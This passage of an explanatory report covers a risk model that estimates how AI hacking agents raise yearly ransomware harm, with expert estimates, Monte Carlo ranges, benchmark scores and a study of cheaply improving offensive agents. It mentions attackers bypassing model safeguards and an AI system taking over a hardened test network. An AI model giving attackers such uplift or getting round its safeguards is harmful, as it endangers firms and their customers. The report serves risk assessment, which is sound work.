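|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | $125m | 18 | $184m |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | $112m | 250 | $130m |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | $170m | 13.2% | $216m |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $117m | $947,000 | $121m |
| All four | – | – | $246m | – | $555m |

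In the harm figures, the experts' ransom estimate means the amount a victim pays if it pays at all, which is the interpretation that fits the baseline.

The probability of success affects the result most at both levels. For the stronger AI, initial access contributes most, rising from 60% to 77%. Modest gains at five steps together double the overall chance of success.

But this ranking is fragile. If the experts had expected 21 groups instead of 18, the number of groups would have had the largest effect. The simulated experts tended to give lower quantities than the human experts, so using the human experts' figures could easily reverse the order. Across all nine scenarios, no input was consistently the most important, though the number of attempts never came first.

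Uncertainty about the baseline affects the estimate even more than the choice of expert. The team's plausible range for the number of ransomware groups is one to 40, which alone moves the estimated yearly harm without any AI from $10 million to $417 million. The range for execution, 20% to 90%, moves it from $42 million to $188 million. A better count of ransomware groups would improve the estimate more than another hacking benchmark.

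### The range of results

Multiplying the most likely values hides this uncertainty, so the team also ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*. It drew each input at random from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplied the draws, and repeated this 100,000 times. The results below use the simulated experts' estimates.

| AI available to attackers | Most likely yearly harm | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
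|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $103m | $9m to $1.7bn |
| AI that solves both benchmarks | $196m | $30m to $2.9bn |

With the AI of 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the figures are much better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

The $103 million here and the $102 million baseline are calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline multiplies most likely values, while the simulation's figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. When many uncertain numbers are multiplied, the peak of the result usually falls well below the product of their separate peaks. The simulation's most likely probability of success with 2025 AI is only 1.6%, although experts thought AI would help at most of the steps.

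The team compared averages and found that the AI of 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. In both cases the simulated experts thought AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off some very high values and lowered the average, so at least part of the apparent fall is probably an artefact.

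### Weak points and the team's replies

The benchmark scores went out of date quickly. The team used scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, but the best Cybench score had reached 82% by November 2025, according to Irregular. Cybench scores have probably reached their ceiling since then. At that point, the risk model produces the same estimate for an AI that can barely solve the benchmark as for GPT-6.2 Astra, which can take over a hardened network. Murray and colleagues therefore require benchmarks with room for improvement, and their method allows a new benchmark to replace an old one. But the experts then have to redo their estimates, which can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario.

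The team also made a crude assumption to convert scores into abilities. The agent behind the BountyBench score had solved five of 47 tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The team added up these ranks and treated the total as the ability to solve all of the 14 easiest tasks and none of the harder ones. This credits the agent with 12 easy tasks it had failed and ignores three hard ones it had solved.

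The baseline also rests on some doubtful figures. One estimate of attempts per group, 350 a year, starts from three or four successful attacks per person. Some of the LockBit data behind that per-person figure count affiliates, but elsewhere in the calculation an affiliate can be a whole group of ten. If those affiliates were groups, the same reasoning would give about 35 attempts a year. The team chose 200 attempts a year partly because it gave more weight to a separate estimate of how much work ten people could do. With 35 attempts, the baseline harm would fall from $104 million to $18 million.

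The team replies that gangs do not publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so it used wide ranges and had an expert review each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of 12 probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is good evidence that the reviewer would notice a large error in a familiar step, but weaker evidence that the reviewer would notice one in a quantity that nobody has measured.

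Multiplying the average success rates for each step can also underestimate the risk, because the same groups tend to do well at every step. Suppose half the groups succeed 90% of the time at each of two steps, and the other half 30%. The average at each step is 60%, so multiplying the averages implies that 36% of attempts will pass both. The true figure is 45%, because most of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled. The probability used for the second step should therefore be 75%, the success rate among attackers who passed the first.

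The team did ask experts for probabilities that assumed success at the previous step, so the method is sound if experts can make that adjustment in their heads. This is difficult, particularly for lateral movement, where a single probability has to cover every move across the network. The team also argued that linking the steps to benchmark scores captures some of the dependence between them, though it does not capture all of it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that better odds of success would probably attract more attackers, but their calculation treats the odds and the number of attackers separately.

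The risk model assumes each step either succeeds or fails, which leaves out partial successes. On the baseline figures, about 32 attacks a year would steal a firm's data but fail to encrypt its machines. The model counts these as harmless, although many gangs now make their money from stolen data alone.

Defenders use AI as well, but the estimates assume that defences stay the same. The team expected attackers to adopt AI faster and said that later versions could include defenders' gains. Those gains could be large, because reductions in an attacker's chance of success at each step multiply. If AI-assisted defence made each of the nine uncertain steps 17% less likely to succeed, in relative terms, it would cancel the whole rise from $104 million to $555 million. Small firms may not achieve even that, because many are slow to install updates.

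The team also assumed that every attacker had unrestricted access to the AI, arguing that people could still bypass the safeguards of leading models. It suggested adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. The assumption is close to true for open-weight models.

### Scores from cyber ranges

Results from cyber ranges would suit some of the model's inputs better than results from puzzles. The team considered MHBench, the set of networks used to test Incalmo, but chose only Cybench and BountyBench. It admitted that neither suited lateral movement well. The simulated experts expected even a very capable AI to raise the success rate of lateral movement only from 65% to 71%, because they thought it could not get past a properly divided network.

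GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy, whose three parts had separate administrators, is a reason to revise that estimate, but it is not conclusive because of the router error and the lack of a security team. If experts raised the probabilities of lateral movement and privilege escalation to 95% each, the stronger AI's probability of success would rise from 13% to 20%, and the yearly harm from $555 million to about $860 million.

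A solve rate from a range covers several steps, so it would have to replace the figures for all of them together, not just the one for lateral movement. The range would also need an active defender and weaknesses typical of small firms. Uplift trials like RAND's could supply other inputs, but Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks because such trials are expensive and go out of date quickly.

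They also describe how actual losses could show that a risk model is wrong. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses hardly change, its inputs need re-examining. That test is hard to apply to this scenario because published totals combine all kinds of gangs and victims, and nobody reports how many of the attackers used AI.

### Attackers who improve their agents

Even a current benchmark score measures an agent as the testers set it up, and a criminal can keep improving the agent. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that a fixed score therefore understates the risk. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and success may pay enough to justify the computing cost.

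The group, mostly from Princeton University, started with an agent that solved 58% of a set of CTF tasks in a single attempt. With less than $36 of computing, and no help from experts or a stronger model, they raised its score to above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%. Part of the gain came from allowing repeated attempts, which a criminal can often make too.

Current agents may not improve by the same amount. Wei and colleagues tested one older open-weight model on 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students, so the improvement amounts to eight or nine extra tasks. A frontier agent that its developer has already tuned may have less to gain, and the same methods may not help with harder tasks. But a group with $1 million could spend far more than $36 and try methods that the experiment did not.

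Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. That higher score would be a better input to SaferAI's calculation than the result of a single attempt.

Gains were smaller when the agent could not start again from the same position. A company's network may lock an account or block an address after a few failures, which limits what an attacker can learn during one break-in. But a group that attacks 200 companies a year can improve its agent between attacks.
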